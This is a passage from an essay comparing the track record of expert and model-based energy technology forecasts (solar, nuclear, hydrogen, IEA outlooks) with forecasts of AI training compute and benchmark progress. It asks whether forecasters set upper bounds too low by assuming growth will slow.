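*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) is the test most comparable to the AI surveys, because it used ranges that experts had stated. It compared experts' ranges for six energy technologies with 2019 costs, and did the same for forecasts generated from past data by two simple rules, Wright's law and a steady yearly fall in cost. The ranges from the rules contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer. But both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng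 and colleagues think the likely reason is that policy and markets changed across the whole energy sector. If so, the errors share a cause, and the results for the six technologies are closer to one observation than to six independent ones.

Way and colleagues report better results for Wright's law. In earlier tests on 50 technologies, with about 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, the errors closely matched the stated uncertainty. In their own tests on solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. However, they used the actual production figures for the later years. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to predict production too, and the IEA was most wrong about production.

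Experts seem to do better with questions about a technology's design. Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much customisation each buyer needs, then used the answers to pick a rate of cost decline from similar technologies. The resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100% for three kinds of solar and wind power, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*.

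### Forecasts that were too high

In the XPT's forecasts of green technology for 2024, the domain experts were even further off than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports. These are errors in medians over only two years, and the published summary doesn't show whether the outcomes fell outside the forecasters' ranges.

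Both technologies were just getting started. When the world total is 10,000 tonnes, a single large plant that opens late can account for most of a forecast's error. Hydrogen also had too short a history to show how quickly its cost would fall. *The structure of technological learning* finds that equally defensible models of electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen, give very different cost projections even when they assume the same learning rate.

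Using data that Lopez and colleagues published in 2025, Pielke's *Hits and Misses* reports that nuclear generation has been below every one of the IEA's climate-goal scenarios since 2010. These scenarios describe what the world would have to do to meet a goal, and the world hasn't done it, so the shortfall is weaker evidence against the IEA's judgment than it seems. But solar power exceeded scenarios of the same kind, so the IEA misjudged the mix of energy sources as well as how much effort the world would make. According to UTS's *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000 2020*, Sven Teske's review of the Outlook's editions from 2000 to 2020 also found that they overestimated nuclear power, fossil fuels and carbon capture.

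The IEA's coal projections show that experts do not always expect growth to fade. The 2006–2008 editions, written while emissions were growing fast, projected a massive rise in coal-fired electricity, and the IEA cut the projection substantially by 2010. Its analysts had wrongly extended a fast trend.

Optimists about solar power have made the same mistake. As an illustration, and with caveats, *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing by 42.5% a year. On the IEA's figures, even 15.5 terawatts of panels would supply only 18%, and the world adds about 0.6 terawatts a year. Solar's share is larger under some ways of counting, but 20% by 2027 is out of reach under all of them.

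### Seven points of comparison

The table compares two energy quantities with two from AI.

| Criterion | Carbon dioxide emissions | Solar power | Training compute | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the bound meant | Top scenario, no probability | Top scenario or high case, mostly no probability | Budget or chip ceiling, sometimes an upper quantile | Often only a quartile, sometimes a 95th percentile |
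| Length of forecast | Up to 110 years | About 2 to 30 years | About 2 to 12 years, some to 2050 | About 1 to 5 years |
| Inertia of existing equipment | High | Low for yearly additions | Low for the record run | Almost none |
| Cost decline with volume | Indirect, through cheaper alternatives | Strong | Chips get cheaper, but record runs get dearer | Indirect, through cheaper compute |
| Number of decision-makers | Billions of people, every government | Millions of buyers, a few important governments | A handful of companies | A handful of leading developers |
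| Physical limits | Distant | Distant for panels, nearer for grids | Power and chips, perhaps within years | 100% |
| Quality of measurement | Within about 6% | Good, with some differences in counting | Outside estimates, none for the newest leading closed models | Exact scores on tests that change or contain errors |

Inertia is probably the most important difference between electricity emissions and AI compute. If power stations last 40 years, about one in 40 closes each year. Even if every station built from tomorrow emitted nothing, emissions from electricity would fall by only about 2.5% a year with flat demand. They can't rise by half in a year either, because that would require building half as many power stations again. A company that wants a training run three times larger than the last one has no such stock to replace. It needs enough chips in one place, or in several connected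 places, for a few months.

The IEA's record supports this. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate in the same editions that greatly underestimated solar. A general lack of skill or an excess of caution therefore can't be the main reason for the solar errors. Total demand depends on a huge stock of buildings, vehicles and factories, while yearly solar sales depend on what people decide to buy that year.

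The number of decision-makers affects totals and maxima differently. World emissions are a sum over billions of choices, so surprises in one place tend to cancel those in another, as they did between rich and developing countries. The largest training run and the best benchmark score are maxima, so a low result at one company doesn't offset a high one at another. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of a run above some size, the chance that at least one does it is 41%. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict what a typical leading company will spend and still set the upper bound for the largest run far too low.

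In both solar power and AI, a physical limit on one method is easy to mistake for a limit on the whole field. *Metals Production Requirements for Rapid Photovoltaics Deployment* (2015) calculated how many thin-film panels of one type the supply of indium, a scarce metal, would allow. If indium production grew by 14.7% a year, the fastest long-run rate for any of 32 metals, factories could make 340 GW of these panels in 2030. The world has since added far more than 340 GW of solar power in a year, mostly with silicon panels. The calculation may well have been right, but it applied to only one type of panel. Similarly, a limit on the electricity at one site restricts only the AI training done there, as long as companies can spread a run over several sites.

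Differences in what the bounds meant limit the comparison more firmly. The IEA's scenarios have no probabilities, so only forecasts with stated ranges, such as those Meng and colleagues tested, can suggest how often an AI panel's 95th percentiles might be exceeded. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of such ranges often find outcomes outside them too frequently. That agrees with the laboratory studies and some AI surveys, but narrow ranges alone don't show a bias towards forecasting slow growth.

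### Do experts assume too early that growth will slow?

The best evidence for a common lesson is that several groups working on different subjects, mostly without contact, each built a slowdown into their forecasts before there was much sign of one. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that academic and professional forecasts of solar power generally assumed that deployment would slow, for reasons such as the cost of storing electricity. Energy modellers added floor costs and limits on growth. Epoch's 2022 simulation of training compute allowed growth to slow to the pace of Moore's law but not to speed up, and the XPT forecasters with lower estimates of algorithmic progress argued that high growth rates are hard to sustain.

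There may also be a social reason. Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* reports that Ajay Gambhir, who found that offshore wind costs had fallen faster than any of the 2014 forecasts he examined, thinks experts fear ridicule if they forecast steep declines. Experts who wrongly forecast a plateau may have less to fear, because many others make the same mistake.

But the cases that support this lesson are few, and people picked most of them for the size of the error. It is just as easy to list forecasts that were too high, such as those for nuclear power, coal-fired electricity, hydrogen and air capture, the 2007 projection of American data-centre electricity use, and OpenAI's expectation in 2018 that compute would keep doubling every few months for another five years. In the last two cases, a forecaster who had assumed a slowdown would have been right. The lesson doesn't even fit the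 clearest forecasting failure on AI benchmarks. Scores on MATH were still very low in 2021, so forecasters had hardly any fast growth to extrapolate, and they failed to foresee that it was about to start.

A weaker version of the lesson holds despite these objections, because it concerns only upper bounds. Suppose a fast trend has a 15% chance of ending each year. The chance that it lasts five more years is 44%, so a forecaster is right to include a slowdown in the median. The chance that it lasts ten years is 20%, and the chance stays above 5% for 18 years. For any date within those 18 years, the forecaster's 95th percentile should be at least as high as the level the trend would reach if it continued. The IEA's and Epoch's analysts had good reasons to think that growth would slow, which supported a lower central estimate. To justify a low upper bound, they would have needed to be nearly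 certain that the slowdown was about to begin.

The 15% rate is an assumption, and the answer depends on it. If the trend instead had a 40% chance of ending each year, it would have less than a 5% chance of lasting six years. Forecasters could estimate the rate from how long similar trends have lasted, but they would have to include trends that ended early, which people rarely plot.

### Which AI quantities resemble which cases

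Of the fields covered here, solar power most resembles training compute. Both rely on mass-produced hardware that improves every year, and both kept growing after respected analysts expected growth to fade. But growth in compute has required a much faster rise in spending. Yearly solar additions grew tenfold between 2010 and 2019, but because costs fell by about 15% a year, buyers spent only about 2.3 times as much. The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer has doubled every year, which would be a 512-fold increase over nine years. Because growth in compute depends more on rising budgets, a slowdown is more reasonable to expect than it was for solar.

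Compute also depends on buildings and power supplies, which are less like solar panels. Small, standard products can spread quickly because each purchase is a minor risk, while large projects often run late and over budget. *Radical transformation pathway towards sustainable electricity via evolutionary steps* cites figures from Sovacool and colleagues showing average cost overruns of 1% for solar plants, 8% for wind, 71% for hydropower and 117% for nuclear reactors. The solar record is the better guide to how fast compute can grow if chips are the bottleneck, but the nuclear record becomes more relevant if companies have to wait for new power stations, which would be a reason to forecast slower growth.

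Total data-centre electricity use is more like emissions, because it is a sum over many sites and most of next year's consumption will come from buildings that already exist. The largest errors in forecasting it so far have been overestimates. But the part that serves AI is growing much faster than the rest, and as its share grows, the total will behave less like emissions.

Robots and other uses of AI that need new physical equipment are more like hydrogen and air capture. Forecasters predict growth from almost nothing, based on prototypes and announced plans, before anyone has built the plants. The 2016 survey of AI researchers similarly predicted laundry-folding robots too early. Once such a technology sells in volume and its costs begin to fall, solar power may become the better comparison, and forecasts could become too low.

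Benchmark scores have no close equivalent in energy. They can rise from near zero to near the maximum in a few years, with no factories to build, and then the data series ends. Researchers have some trust in the cost rules that Way and colleagues used because they could test them on decades of prices for 50 technologies. Few AI benchmarks stay unsolved long enough for forecasters to measure a forecast's error and use it to set the next upper bound on the same test.
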